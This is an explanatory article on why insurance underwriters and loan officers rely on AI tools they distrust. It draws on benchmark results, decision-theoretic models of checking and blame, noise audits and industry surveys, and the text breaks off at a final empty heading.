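# Why professionals keep using AI tools they do not trust: evidence from underwriting and other expert risk assessment

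## Underwriting with AI tools: what trust, reliance and calibration mean

Underwriting is deciding whether to accept an insurance risk or grant a loan, and at what price and on what terms. An insurance underwriter estimates how likely a customer is to claim and what the claims would cost, and a loan underwriter estimates whether a borrower will repay. At many banks, loan officers who can approve loans do this job, so "underwriter" here includes them. Lenders have used statistical scores for decades. Language models can read brokers' emails and inspection reports as well as tables of numbers, so software can now take on a wider range of tasks.

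The AI tools discussed here give the underwriter a score, price, summary or recommendation, and a person makes the final decision. In surveys, many professionals say they doubt such tools but use them anyway. Whether that is a mistake depends on how often the tool is right and whether its user can tell good advice from bad. The everyday word "trust" does not distinguish between these.

### One insurance submission and one loan

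A broker sends an insurer a submission for a furniture workshop: an application form, an inspection report, financial statements and a record of past claims. For a very small workshop, the insurer might want software to handle the whole file, which the industry calls straight-through processing. Richardson, Meyers and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting*, tested this on invented applications for Business Owner Policies, a standard package of cover for small firms. Underwriting rules set the thresholds and exclusions, and a language model finds the relevant facts in a description of the business. The software then accepts the application, rejects it or refers it to a person. The best of three versions looked up guidebook passages, checked outside data and worked through the rules one at a time. Its advantage was largest where the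 rules took several steps or the application left facts out, because it was less likely to decide without support.

The workshop is big enough to need an underwriter. *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique* (Roy and Singh, 2026) describes how an AI system might process such a file. A language model with read-only access to databases extracts the risk factors from the documents, checks them against the insurer's guidelines and computes a preliminary premium. A second prompt tells the same model to review its draft sceptically and list unsupported facts and breaches of the guidelines. The model then revises the draft once. The underwriter sees a recommendation to bind (issue the cover), decline or refer, with a source for each supporting fact and a list of unresolved points. She can accept, modify or override the recommendation, and the system logs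 what she did.

An override is any final decision that departs from the tool's recommendation. Underwriters have the formal right to override anything in the file, but in practice they use it only at the end, when they make the final decision. If the tool has misread a workshop's floor area, the premium will also be wrong, and the underwriter will correct it only if something prompts her to recheck the inspection report.

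Suppose a bakery asks a bank for $80,000 to buy ovens. Software turns its bank statements and tax returns into a table of income, debts and balances. A scoring model uses the table to estimate the probability of default, and a pricing rule converts that probability into an interest rate or a recommendation to decline. The loan officer can approve a loan the tool would decline, decline one it would approve, or change the amount and the rate. Her best reason for doing so is usually soft information, meaning facts about an applicant that are hard to record as data. For example, the bakery's deposits collapsed in March because a burst pipe closed the shop, but the scoring model's data include only the collapse. *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, a study of small-business lending, observes that many lenders keep loan officers because of such facts. Liu examined a small-business lender whose files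 preserve all the recorded accounting and demographic data its loan officers used, so the part of each decision driven by those data can be separated from the rest. We need the field evidence to judge whether the rest improves the decision.

### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an act

In 2004, John Lee and Katrina See defined trust in automation as the attitude that a system will help its user reach a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, keeps that definition and distinguishes trust from reliance. Reliance is behaviour, in this case an underwriter acting on the tool's output. Researchers can measure trust with a questionnaire, but they have to look at decisions to measure reliance.

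Trust and reliance often go together, but neither requires the other. An underwriter can think well of a scoring model and still set it aside on a file she knows better, or she can use a model she distrusts. *Understanding Collaboration between Professional Designers and Decision-making AI* (Ogawa, Okafuji and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with graphic designers at an advertising company that had built a scoring tool into their work, and points out that an employer can compel people to use a tool whatever they think of it. Graphic design is very different from underwriting, but there is similar compulsion in any firm where the score appears on the screen before the file.

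Trust is calibrated when it matches how accurate the tool is, both overall and on the case at hand. Matching it to the individual case is much harder. An underwriter who knows only that a tool is right nine times in ten has no reason to override it on any particular file. She also needs to know which files it is likely to get wrong, such as those for an unusual trade or a business that changed hands last year.

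Over-reliance means following a tool when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. In a 1997 paper on automation, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley called roughly the same two errors "misuse" and "disuse", and these older terms still appear in the literature.

Automation bias, one cause of over-reliance, is the tendency to accept automated advice, or to miss what the tool failed to flag, because the person checks less. Psychologists call acting on wrong advice an error of commission, and overlooking a problem because no warning appeared an error of omission. For the furniture workshop, an error of commission would be binding the policy because the tool recommended it, despite contrary evidence in the file. An error of omission would be failing to notice that the last safety inspection was six years ago because the tool did not list it as a concern.

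Omissions deserve more attention in underwriting than they get, because so much of the tools' output is summary. In Roy and Singh's test on 500 commercial cases, the model left out at least one key risk factor, such as an outdated safety inspection, in 35% of cases without the reviewing step and 12% with it. The developers ran this test on their own system. Even with the reviewing step, an underwriter who read only the summary would miss a key risk factor in about one file in eight, with nothing on the screen to indicate the gap.

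### A hundred files

Suppose a tool gives yes-or-no recommendations on 100 files and is right on 90 of them. An underwriter follows it on 85 of those 90 and on 7 of the 10 it gets wrong.

| | Underwriter follows | Underwriter overrides | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool right | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Tool wrong | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 92 | 8 | 100 |

Her acceptance rate of 92% is close to the tool's accuracy of 90%, but it doesn't show whether she accepted the right recommendations. Her over-reliance rate, calculated from the bottom row alone, is 70%, because she followed the tool on 7 of its 10 errors. She rejected 5 of the 90 good recommendations in the top row, which gives an under-reliance rate of 5.6%. Her final decisions are right on the 85 files where she followed good advice and the 3 where she rejected bad advice, so her accuracy is 88%, two percentage points lower than the tool's alone.

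The acceptance rate is therefore a poor guide to how well she used the tool. She accepted most of its errors, and most of her overrides replaced correct recommendations, but a manager who saw only the 92% might conclude that she relied on it appropriately. On yes-or-no files, overriding a wrong recommendation removes an error and overriding a right one creates an error, so overriding raises accuracy only if more than half of the overrides fall on the tool's mistakes. Only 3 in 8 of hers did, so her overrides lowered accuracy.

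Reducing over-reliance does not always improve accuracy either. If the underwriter became more suspicious and overrode 6 of the 10 bad recommendations, but also 12 of the 90 good ones, her over-reliance would fall from 70% to 40%, but her accuracy would also fall, from 88% to 84%. If an experiment reported only over-reliance, this change would look like a success.

Accuracy also has a weakness, because it counts all errors equally. Suppose the three errors she caught were bad loans that would have lost $40,000 each, and the five she introduced were good loans she declined, each worth $4,000 in profit. She saved the bank $120,000 and cost it $20,000, a net gain of $100,000, even though her changes lowered accuracy to 88%.

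### Why the first judgement matters

The table also leaves out what the underwriter would have decided without the tool. Imagine two underwriters, Ana and Ben, who both produce the results above. Before seeing any advice, Ana was right on 65 of the 90 files that the tool got right and on 3 of the 10 that it got wrong. Ben was right on 85 of the 90 files that the tool got right and on all 10 that it got wrong.

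In Ana's seven cases of over-reliance, she and the tool had made the same mistake independently, so the tool neither caused her error nor corrected it. Ben had the right answer on all seven and changed it to the tool's wrong one.

Raees and Papangelis describe two measures, introduced by Max Schemmer and colleagues in 2023, that capture this difference. Relative AI reliance is how often a person who starts out wrong switches to the right answer when the tool is right. Relative self-reliance is how often a person who starts out right keeps their answer when the tool is wrong.

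| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before seeing the advice | 68% | 95% |
| Accuracy after seeing the advice | 88% | 88% |
| Over-reliance | 70% | 70% |
| Under-reliance | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Relative AI reliance | 20 of 25 (80%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |
| Relative self-reliance | 3 of 3 (100%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |

The tool has made Ana much better and Ben worse, but counting final decisions would not show this. Ben's bank should worry about how he uses the tool, and Ana's bank about what happens when the tool is down.

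In 20 of the 22 laboratory studies in the review, participants made a decision, saw the advice and then decided again. But 20 of the 22 used laypeople or crowd workers, so the cleanest measurements come mostly from people who have no professional judgement to give up. In real underwriting, the decisions come from professionals, but their first judgement is missing. The log in Roy and Singh's system keeps the model's analysis, the underwriter's actions and the final decision, but no earlier opinion, because the underwriter begins from the recommendation. Company records of that kind can be used to measure over-reliance and under-reliance if the right answers are known, but they cannot show whether an underwriter changed their mind to follow the model or already agreed with it.

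### A calibrated score is a different thing

"Calibrated" can also describe a tool's scores, as distinct from a person's trust in the tool. A score is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about one in ten loans given a 10% probability of default do default.

A person's trust can be well calibrated even when the model's score is not, and vice versa. A loan officer who treats every applicant with a 10% predicted risk of default as "safe" has badly calibrated trust, even if the score is well calibrated. Her colleague may know that another model overstates the risk of lending to restaurants and adjust for it, in which case his trust is calibrated although the score is not. A well-calibrated model also isn't necessarily useful. If 6% of a bank's borrowers default, a model that assigns 6% to every applicant is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the bank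 distinguish between applicants.

### Why underwriters find it hard to learn when a tool is right

An underwriter may wait years to learn how a decision turned out, while a weather forecaster knows by the next evening whether it rained. A five-year loan can default in its fourth year, and a liability policy can bring a claim long after it has expired. By then the lender or insurer may have replaced the model, and the underwriter may have moved to another team.

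Even when outcomes arrive, a single one is weak evidence of whether a score was right. A default on a loan scored at 10% does not show that the score was wrong, since one such loan in ten should default. If the score is exactly right and loans fail independently, most batches of 100 such loans will still have anywhere from about 4 to 16 defaults (the expected number is 10 and the standard deviation is 3). An underwriter would need several hundred similar loans, all old enough to have defaulted, before she could tell from her own experience whether a score was accurate or off by a few percentage points.

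When an underwriter declines a bakery's loan application, the bank never sees whether the bakery would have repaid. If she follows an AI tool's wrong recommendation to approve a loan, the mistake eventually appears as a loss. An underwriter who learns from her own files can therefore discover this kind of over-reliance, but not the kind where she follows a wrong recommendation to decline.

The loans she approves against the tool's advice do not fill the gap. Suppose the tool recommends declining 200 applicants, the underwriter approves 40 of them anyway, and 36 of the 40 repay. She picked those 40 because she had learned something good about them, so their repayment record is very weak evidence about how the other 160 would have done, and it does not show that the tool is too strict.

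### Underwriters disagree with one another

One way around the missing outcomes is to compare the tool's decisions with those experienced underwriters would have made. This comparison is only reliable to the extent that underwriters agree with each other, and the evidence is that they agree rather poorly. *Noise* (Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, 2016) describes a longtime customer of a financial services firm who accidentally sent the same application to two of its offices. Staff in both offices were supposed to follow the same guidelines, but their quotes were so far apart that the customer took the business to a competitor.

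Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues use "noise" to mean unwanted variation between judgements of the same case, as distinct from bias, which pushes all the judgements the same way. A noise audit measures it by having several professionals judge identical files independently. *Noise*, a 2021 book by Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, reports an audit at an insurance company. The median difference between two underwriters who priced the same case was 55% of the average of their two quotes. Executives had expected about 10%. Quotes of $14,500 and $25,500, for example, differ by 55% of their average.

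Lenders' judgements are inconsistent too. Sachan, Almaghrabi and colleagues (2024), in *Human-AI Collaboration to Mitigate Decision Noise in Financial Underwriting*, worked with a specialist lending firm and compared its underwriters' manual judgements with the decisions supported by a model of the evidence in each file. Their main warning is that a firm that automates before it audits its past decisions will build its own inconsistency into the software, because developers use those decisions as labels to train and test the tool. Inconsistency also affects bank supervision. *Weighted Noise*, a study of US bank examiners, found that they treated even relatively objective issues as matters of judgement.

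Roy and Singh defined the correct decision as the consensus of experienced underwriters, with a senior reviewer settling disputes. They report that their full system matched this decision in 96% of cases, against 100% for the manual process, which scored 100% by definition. A single underwriter working alone would have scored lower, perhaps much lower judging by the audit figures. The comparison therefore measures how closely the tool reproduces a panel's decisions, but not whether those decisions led to profitable business.

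### Whether language models give the same answer twice

The tools are also noisy. In *Benchmarking Agents in Insurance Underwriting Environments*, Dsouza, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2026) measured some of this noise with UNDERWRITE, a test they built at the data company Snorkel AI with the help of chartered underwriters. The test uses a fictional insurer with its own guidelines and a database of nine tables, some of them deliberately easy to confuse. A language model helps an underwriter with tasks such as classifying a business, checking whether the insurer wants that kind of risk, or setting a deductible. Another model plays the underwriter and gives at most two facts at a time, so the model being tested has to ask good questions.

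On 300 tasks, 13 models ranged from 30% correct to about 90%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, though the paper gives its score as both 90.3% and 88.3%. The models also attempted tasks up to four times, and a task counted as solved only if every run succeeded. For the two strongest models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, success fell by roughly 20%. If a model that is right 90% of the time failed at random, it would succeed four times in a row on only 66% of tasks, a drop of more than a quarter. The smaller drop suggests that failures cluster on particular tasks. This makes calibrated trust slightly easier, since an underwriter can in principle learn which tasks those are.

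The kind of error matters as much as the rate. On tasks that called for product recommendations, the two small versions of GPT-5 named products that the fictional insurer does not sell in 58% to 66% of cases. These were ordinary insurance products that other companies sell, so they would not look odd to an experienced reader. Models also did worse where the right answer depended on the insurer's private rules. Claude Haiku 4.5 was nearly perfect on the least surprising answers and 66% correct on the most surprising. An underwriter who tests a tool on textbook cases will trust it too much on her own company's exceptions.

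Snorkel AI has since published results for newer models. GPT-5.4 is first on the company's *SnorkelUnderwrite* leaderboard with 91%. This is barely an improvement on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but there was little room for one because the automatic grader agrees with human graders only 94.5% of the time. Some scores also differ from those in the paper (Gemini 2.5 Pro has 56.3% on the leaderboard and 72.7% in the paper), so gaps of a few points between models mean little.

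Snorkel AI has archived that version and replaced it with a harder one, in which models must use incomplete evidence scattered over several places to reach decisions that an auditor could follow. Grok 4.7 has the best score so far, 30.5%, with GLM 5.3 and Nemotron 3 Ultra within a point of it. The fall from 91% to 30.5% reflects the harder test. The new tasks are proprietary, according to Snorkel AI's *Benchmarks for what frontier AI hasn't solved* page, so outsiders cannot check whether they resemble real files or are merely hard. A tool's accuracy on routine look-ups therefore gives an underwriter no basis for trusting it on a file with incomplete evidence. The published scores count single attempts, so it is still unknown how often a model that succeeds once would succeed again on the same file.

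## Why relying on a distrusted tool can make sense to the person using it

An underwriter with good reason to doubt a tool still has to decide each case. She can work it out alone, accept the tool's answer, or use the answer and check it. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) models many users who face one task after another, gives them the same three options, and counts checking as a burden. Accepting the answer of a tool she distrusts may still be her best option, because working alone or checking the answer may leave her worse off.

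### Her own judgement may be worse

Ana, the underwriter in the earlier example, was right on 68% of files working alone, and the tool was right on 90%. She can correctly believe that the tool gets one file in ten wrong and still do much better by following it. If a file needs an hour and she has only ten minutes, following the tool makes sense as long as it is more accurate than she would be in those ten minutes.

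Effort can tip the balance even for someone more accurate than the tool. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, model a person who either accepts the advice or solves the task alone. Call the stake the difference to that person between being right and being wrong. Solving the task alone gains them their accuracy advantage times the stake, and costs them effort. They therefore accept the advice when

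tool's accuracy ≥ own accuracy − (effort ÷ stake)

Working alone, Ben was right on 95% of files, while the tool was right on 90%. If being right instead of wrong is worth $200 to him, working out a file himself gains him $10 on average over accepting the tool's advice. If he would pay more than $10 to avoid that effort, he does better by accepting the advice, even though he knows the tool is less accurate than he is. He already judges the tool's accuracy correctly, so teaching him more about it would not change what he does.

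The model assumes that people know both accuracies for the task at hand. Underwriters seldom do, because outcomes arrive late or never. For cases with no known right answer, Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, propose instead repeating the request, rewording it, and varying the details of the case to see whether the language model's recommendation holds. Recommendations that held in more of these tests tended to be ones on which people agreed with one another. Such agreement doesn't show that a recommendation is accurate, but the tests give an underwriter a way to judge it besides her general opinion of the tool.

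If this comparison explains reliance, underwriters who have spare time and know they are better than the tool on some types of files should follow it less on those files than weaker colleagues do. If they follow it just as often, their reliance has another cause.

### When a check pays

Checking lets the underwriter use the tool without taking its answer on faith. Let *e* be the chance that the tool is wrong on a file, *d* the chance that a check finds the error, *L* the loss avoided by finding it, and *k* the cost of the check. On average, a check pays if

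*e* × *d* × *L* > *k*

Suppose a tool is wrong on 5% of files, each error loses the firm $4,000, and a check costs $60 and catches half of the errors. Each check saves the firm 5% × 50% × $4,000 = $100 on average, so the firm wants the underwriter to check. But suppose she bears a tenth of the loss, through a smaller bonus or a poor review, and all of the $60, through her own effort and delays to her other files. A check then saves her $10 on average and costs her $60, so she does not check.

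Checking the tool's work is worthwhile for the firm if the tool is wrong on more than 3% of files, but for the underwriter only if it is wrong on more than 30%. She could therefore truthfully say in a survey that the tool is wrong on 20% of files and that she does not trust it, yet still pass its work unchecked.

This reasoning depends heavily on the assumption that she bears the whole burden of checking. If the firm pays for her time and nobody counts her files, she loses little by checking and may check more than the firm would like. The inequality also treats a check as a single act, but in practice she chooses how long to keep looking.

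In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) calculates how long to keep looking for an error. In his example, an error takes an average of five minutes to find, ten minutes to repair, and 600 minutes to deal with later if nobody finds it, so finding it now saves 590 minutes. If an error remains, one more minute of looking has about a one-in-five chance of finding it, which saves 118 minutes on average. The extra minute therefore saves more time than it takes only while the chance that an error remains is above 1 in 118, or about 0.85%.

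A worker who judges the tool's accuracy correctly stops checking at that point whether the tool started out wrong on 2% of tasks or on 20%. A more accurate tool therefore makes the work faster but leaves just as many errors in it, until errors are so rare that checking is not worth the time. If the worker bears only a tenth of the 600 minutes, the stopping point rises from 0.85% to 10% (5 ÷ 50), and the worker won't check a tool that is wrong on 5% of tasks.

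Lijo also compares overestimating a tool's accuracy with underestimating it. If the tool errs on more than 8.5% of tasks, a worker who thinks it ten times more accurate than it is will finish each task about 12 minutes sooner, but lose 33.5 minutes overall once later repairs are counted. A worker who thinks it ten times less accurate than it is loses only 7 minutes. Too little trust therefore wastes less time than too much, provided that it leads the worker to check the tool's output.

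Paying people for accurate work is a poor way to get them to check an accurate tool. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) generalises Bastani and Cachon's 2025 result that, if pay depends only on the accuracy of the finished work, the cost of keeping people checking grows without limit as the tool improves. With the figures above, a check raises the underwriter's chance of a correct file by 5% × 50%, or 2.5 percentage points, so a bonus for each correct file must exceed $2,400 to cover her $60 of effort. If the tool improves until it is wrong on only 0.5% of files, the bonus must exceed $24,000. The firm would pay this bonus on nearly every file, because nearly every file would be correct even without a check.

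The theory predicts that people will check more when more money is at risk and less when the tool gets better. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua tested the second prediction on recruiters. Lijo cites experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people weighed the effort of checking against the stakes. People should also check more when checking is easier, though *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) distinguishes cited sources, which make an answer easier to verify, from explanations, which may only make it feel complete. It would count against the theory if underwriters who bear the same share of every loss checked $400,000 loans no more often than $4,000 ones.

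### When blame is uneven

Sometimes the underwriter has checked and disagrees with the tool, which recommends declining the bakery's loan when she would approve it. Let *p* be the probability, in her view, that the tool is right. Since the decision is yes or no, the probability that she is right is, in her view, 1 − *p*. Let *F* be her penalty for following the tool when it is wrong, *O* her penalty for overriding it when it is right, and *c* the effort of an override, such as writing a justification.

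If she follows the tool, she expects to lose (1 − *p*)*F*. If she overrides it, she spends *c* for certain and expects to lose *pO* as well. Following is cheaper when

(1 − *p*)*F* < *pO* + *c*

Moving the terms with *p* to one side gives *F* − *c* < *p*(*F* + *O*), and so

*p* > (*F* − *c*) ÷ (*F* + *O*)

With equal penalties and no effort, the threshold is 50%, so she chooses whichever answer she thinks is more likely to be right. With *F* = 1, *O* = 3 and *c* = 0, the threshold falls to 25%. If she gives the tool a 40% chance of being right, her expected penalty is 0.6 for following it and 1.2 for overriding it, so she follows a recommendation that she thinks is probably wrong.

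She might well expect *O* to be larger than *F*. If the loan defaults after she follows the tool, she can point out that the bank chose it, but if she overrode the tool, the file shows that she ignored a warning.

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) formalises this argument. A person's preferences are recommendation-dependent if advice changes what they stand to lose, as well as what they believe. In the model, someone with private knowledge of a case chooses between a safe action and a risky one. The organisation cares only about the outcome, but the decision-maker suffers an extra loss if they depart from the recommendation and turn out to be wrong.

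The paper's main examples are judges and doctors, but the model also applies to lending, where declining is the safe action. Suppose that turning away a good borrower costs the bank $4,000 and a default costs it $40,000. The bank wants its loan officer to approve any loan with a default risk of up to 4,000 ÷ 44,000, or 9.1%. But suppose that if she approves a loan the tool recommended declining and the borrower defaults, she faces trouble she would pay $40,000 to avoid. She then counts the default as an $80,000 loss, so her own limit is 4,000 ÷ 84,000, or 4.8%. (This is the blame threshold with *F* = 4,000, *O* = 80,000 and *c* = 0.) After taking the tool's advice into account, she puts the bakery's risk at 7%. That is above her limit, so she declines the loan, even though the bank would expect to make $920 on it.

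McLaughlin and Spiess prove that a larger extra penalty makes people follow advice more often and never makes the organisation better off. Giving a recommendation can even be worse than giving no recommendation. If Ben feared contradicting the tool enough, he would override it only when he was certain, and his accuracy would fall from 95% towards the tool's 90%.

The extra penalty can come from a manager, an audit or a lawsuit, but in the paper it also follows from loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than gains of the same size. If the officer treats the recommended action as her starting point, a default on a loan she approved against advice feels like a loss she brought on herself. When losses weigh twice as much as gains, the extra penalty is exactly the $40,000 in the example. A bank could remove the fear of an audit by changing its rules, but loss aversion would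 remain even if nobody kept a record of overrides.

Wrong approvals should also draw more blame than wrong declines. McLaughlin and Spiess note that a judge who jails a harmless defendant, or a manager who turns away a good applicant, rarely faces scrutiny, because nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. Likewise, nobody sees whether a declined loan would have been repaid. A loan officer who fears blame should therefore follow a doubtful recommendation much more readily when it is to decline than when it is to approve. If she follows both equally readily, or keeps following the tool as much as before when wrong overrides bring no more trouble than wrong agreement, fear of blame is probably not why she relies on it.

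### When the employer sets the price of an override

Parasuraman and Riley defined the use of automation as a person's voluntary choice to switch it on or off. An underwriter whose screen opens with the score does not have that choice. Her employer may leave the final decision to her but make it harder for her to depart from the score, by requiring a written justification, a second signature or an explanation at the monthly meeting.

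In the blame formula this expense is *c*, a fixed amount that she bears even when she turns out to be right. McLaughlin and Spiess treat a term of this kind as an extension of their model, and adding it changes the prediction for an underwriter who is certain that the tool is wrong. She expects no penalty for a wrong override, so fear of blame cannot stop her from overriding, but a large enough *c* can. When *c* is at least as large as *F*, the threshold is zero or lower, and she follows the tool whatever she believes.

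Files with obvious errors are therefore the most informative. If the tool has recorded the workshop's floor area as double its real size, and the underwriter notices but leaves the premium unchanged, she probably thinks correcting the error is more trouble than it is worth to her. Changing how much she trusts the tool would not change that decision.

### Inattention instead of choice

The explanations so far assume that the underwriter weighs her options, at least roughly, but she may not. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued for an explanation based on attention in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments on people working with automated systems. Researchers had usually studied automation bias separately from complacency, the failure to monitor a system closely enough, but Parasuraman and Manzey combined the two in one model of attention. They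 found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention.

An underwriter with a broker on the phone and thirty files in her queue doesn't think about whether the inspection report is worth opening. She may sincerely say in a survey that she does not trust the tool, but that opinion has no effect while she works if nothing brings it to mind. Parasuraman and Riley list a system's reliability and consistency among the things that affect how well people monitor it, so a tool with a long run of correct answers may be especially hard to monitor.

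Choice and habit are not always easy to separate. An underwriter may check the tool's output on her first 300 files, find almost nothing wrong, and sensibly stop checking. A year later, she no longer thinks about whether to check. Her behaviour looks the same throughout, and the difference appears only when conditions change. If the bank announces that a new version of the tool makes more mistakes, an underwriter who had been weighing whether checking was worthwhile would start again, but one acting from habit would not.

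### Observations that would tell the accounts apart

Workload is a poor test of the two accounts because both predict that a busy underwriter will check less. Each check takes time from other waiting files, and she also has less attention to spare. The changes and measurements below distinguish between the accounts better.

| Change or measurement | Checking costs too much | Blame is uneven | Attention lapses |
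|---|---|---|---|
| The bank doubles her penalty for every wrong decision | She checks more | She follows the same advice as before, if overrides take no effort | Little changes |
| Managers can no longer see who overrode the tool | Little changes | She overrides more | Little changes |
| The bank asks her privately how likely the tool is to be right | She thinks it probably right, or has not looked | She thinks it probably wrong, and follows it | She has not noticed the contrary evidence |
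| The system logs which documents she opens | She leaves the contrary document closed | She opens it | She leaves it closed, or opens it and misses the point |

Asking the private question may prompt her to look at evidence she would otherwise have missed. The log avoids this problem but cannot show what she took in.

Holstein and colleagues found some evidence that payment affects how much people rely on AI. They asked 180 people to classify 30 distorted photographs with AI advice. One group earned 6 pence for each correct answer. Another earned 3 pence, plus 3 pence more if they had chosen to solve the image themselves. A third earned 3 pence, plus a 6 pence bonus for solving the image themselves when the AI had low confidence. The targeted bonus reduced over-reliance and improved the final decisions, while the flat bonus led people to pursue the bonus at the expense of accuracy. If reliance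 were purely habitual, a few pence would probably not change it. But participants had to choose explicitly between accepting the advice and solving the image, so they had little opportunity to rely on the AI without noticing that they had a choice.

Professionals' mistakes can be just as hard to interpret. Lijo discusses an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which consultants used AI on a task chosen to be just beyond its abilities. They were faster than consultants without it and 19 percentage points less likely to be right. They may have trusted the AI too much, or they may have judged, correctly, that a mistake in an experiment would have little consequence for them. The published results fit both explanations, and Lijo suggests varying the stakes or telling participants the true error rate to distinguish between them.

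He ran such a test himself, with an AI model as the reviewer. When he told it that the drafts' error rate was a tenth of the real one, it checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures in each brief and missed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs, up from none. The reviewer's instructions stated the costs explicitly, so the result supports the logic of the checking model but isn't evidence that people behave this way.

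A bank could also hide the tool's score on borderline files. An underwriter who uses the score only as information, and reads it correctly, can only do worse without it. McLaughlin and Spiess show that someone who fears contradicting the score may do better without it, because she is free to act on what she knows. Hiding the score might also help an inattentive underwriter by making her read the file. If an underwriter's decisions improved, that would be strong evidence that she had not just been weighing the tool's accuracy against her own, though it would not show whether the cause was fear or inattention.

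## What underwriters and other professionals say they do

*Insurance leaders optimistic about AI's impact on underwriting quality and fraud reduction*, published by the consultancy Capgemini in April 2024, reports that 43% of underwriters "trust and regularly accept" automated recommendations from predictive analytics tools, which use past data to forecast such things as claims. The figure comes from a survey of 201 underwriters for Capgemini's *World Property and Casualty Insurance Report 2024*. (Property and casualty insurance covers damage to property and liability to other people.) Even if Capgemini had drawn its sample at random, the true share could easily be seven points higher or lower. The figure is now mainly of historical interest because it predates the language-model systems described earlier.

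It also combines an attitude with a behaviour. If the underwriters had to agree or disagree with the whole phrase, the other 57% could include people who neither trust nor accept the recommendations, people who trust the model but handle risks too unusual for it, and people who distrust the model but follow it because a manager expects them to. The last group could be anywhere from none to all of the 57%.

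The trade press then separated acceptance from trust. Insurance Portal reported that 43% of underwriters regularly accept automated recommendations, and left out trust. Gangcuangco's *Do underwriters trust AI?* also gave the figure as regular acceptance, despite its title.

The same Capgemini release attributes underwriters' hesitation to tools that seem too complex (67%) and concerns about data integrity (59%). Underwriters who doubt the data have reason to distrust a tool's answers, but complexity can put off even those who believe them. The full report advises insurers to link pay to the adoption of new capabilities. At an insurer that did this, underwriters' acceptance of the tools could rise without any change in trust.

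### Surveys since 2025

In September 2025, hyperexponential, a company that sells pricing and underwriting software, commissioned a survey of 350 underwriters and actuaries in the US and UK. Carrier Management reports that 45% of the underwriters named inaccurate or outdated pricing models as a barrier to good underwriting. That complaint is closer to distrust of a particular tool than what most surveys report, but many of the models were probably not AI, since 85% of the actuaries still used spreadsheets as a core pricing tool. Of the actuaries, who build the models, 38% complained that underwriters or the business had not accepted the models. The figures don't show how many of the underwriters who doubt the models use them for pricing anyway.

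The company's next survey, in June 2026, covered 350 senior underwriters in commercial and specialty insurance. hyperexponential says they included chief underwriting officers and heads of underwriting, so some may have been describing their departments' work more than their own. Rosanes reports in *Underwriters say AI is saving time, not improving decisions* that 51% of those who use AI said its greatest contribution was saving time on manual administration, while 21% said it had improved the quality of their decisions. If both figures come from one question about the greatest contribution, underwriters who saved time and also made better decisions would be counted only once, so more than 21% may have seen their decisions improve.

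Neither figure measures trust. An underwriter may be delighted with a tool that copies data from brokers' emails without ever having asked it for a price. Administrative use still affects her decisions, though. If the tool fills in a workshop's floor area and she prices the policy on that figure, she has relied on the tool, even if she would say the benefit is that it saves her time.

The respondents generally wanted AI to make recommendations and a person to approve them. When asked for their three greatest worries, 44% included losing senior colleagues' judgement before it was passed on, and 40% included AI deciding too early at the expense of the craft. Only 8% said their organisation was investing in coaching and knowledge transfer. If those worries are justified, insurers could keep a human approval step while losing the people best able to spot a bad recommendation.

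Negative results can also benefit a vendor. The company's vice-president of strategy used this survey to argue that the industry builds AI for speed when it needs better judgement. A finding that existing tools save time without improving decisions helps a company that wants to sell a different kind of tool.

Convr, another vendor of underwriting software, surveyed 211 commercial insurance professionals in April 2026, including some at brokerages. Convr (2026) reports that 53.6% had AI in at least one live underwriting workflow, but only 20.4% of leaders were highly confident that their organisation had a clear AI strategy for underwriting. The second figure measures confidence in the employer's plans, and an underwriter could doubt those plans but still think highly of the scoring model. The gap that Convr describes between adoption and confidence therefore does not show that underwriters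 distrust the tools.

Sixfold, which also sells an AI underwriting platform, surveyed 543 underwriters and underwriting executives in the US and Europe. According to Insurance Journal's *Bring It On* (2026), 72% said a structured AI strategy would matter to them when considering a new job, and 86% of the underwriters were optimistic about what AI would do for the industry. Sixfold approached only people at companies already using or piloting AI, so it missed companies that had rejected it, and perhaps underwriters who had moved there to avoid it.

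AM Best, a credit-rating agency with no underwriting platform to promote, published answers in April 2026 from more than 150 insurers and managing general agents, which are firms that underwrite on insurers' behalf. 41% said they were actively using AI across core business areas. Among those that had introduced AI, 63% reported a small improvement in workforce productivity and satisfaction, and 11% reported a significant one. The respondents answered on behalf of their companies. AM Best rates or assesses those companies, which may have encouraged respondents to sound well organised.

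| Survey | Attitude it measured | Behaviour it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Capgemini, 2024 | Trust in automated recommendations | Regular acceptance, in the same figure |
| hyperexponential, 2025 | Whether poor pricing models hinder underwriting | The employer's investment in technology |
| hyperexponential, 2026 | What AI has contributed | Whether the respondent uses AI |
| Convr, 2026 | Confidence in the employer's AI strategy | Whether AI is in live use at work |
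| Sixfold, 2026 | Optimism, and preferences between employers | Use or piloting by the employer, as a condition of taking part |
| AM Best, 2026 | The company's view of its productivity gains | Use across the company |

Only Capgemini's figure covers both whether a person trusts a tool's recommendations and whether that same person accepts them, but the two cannot be separated.

### What a gap between trust and use would mean

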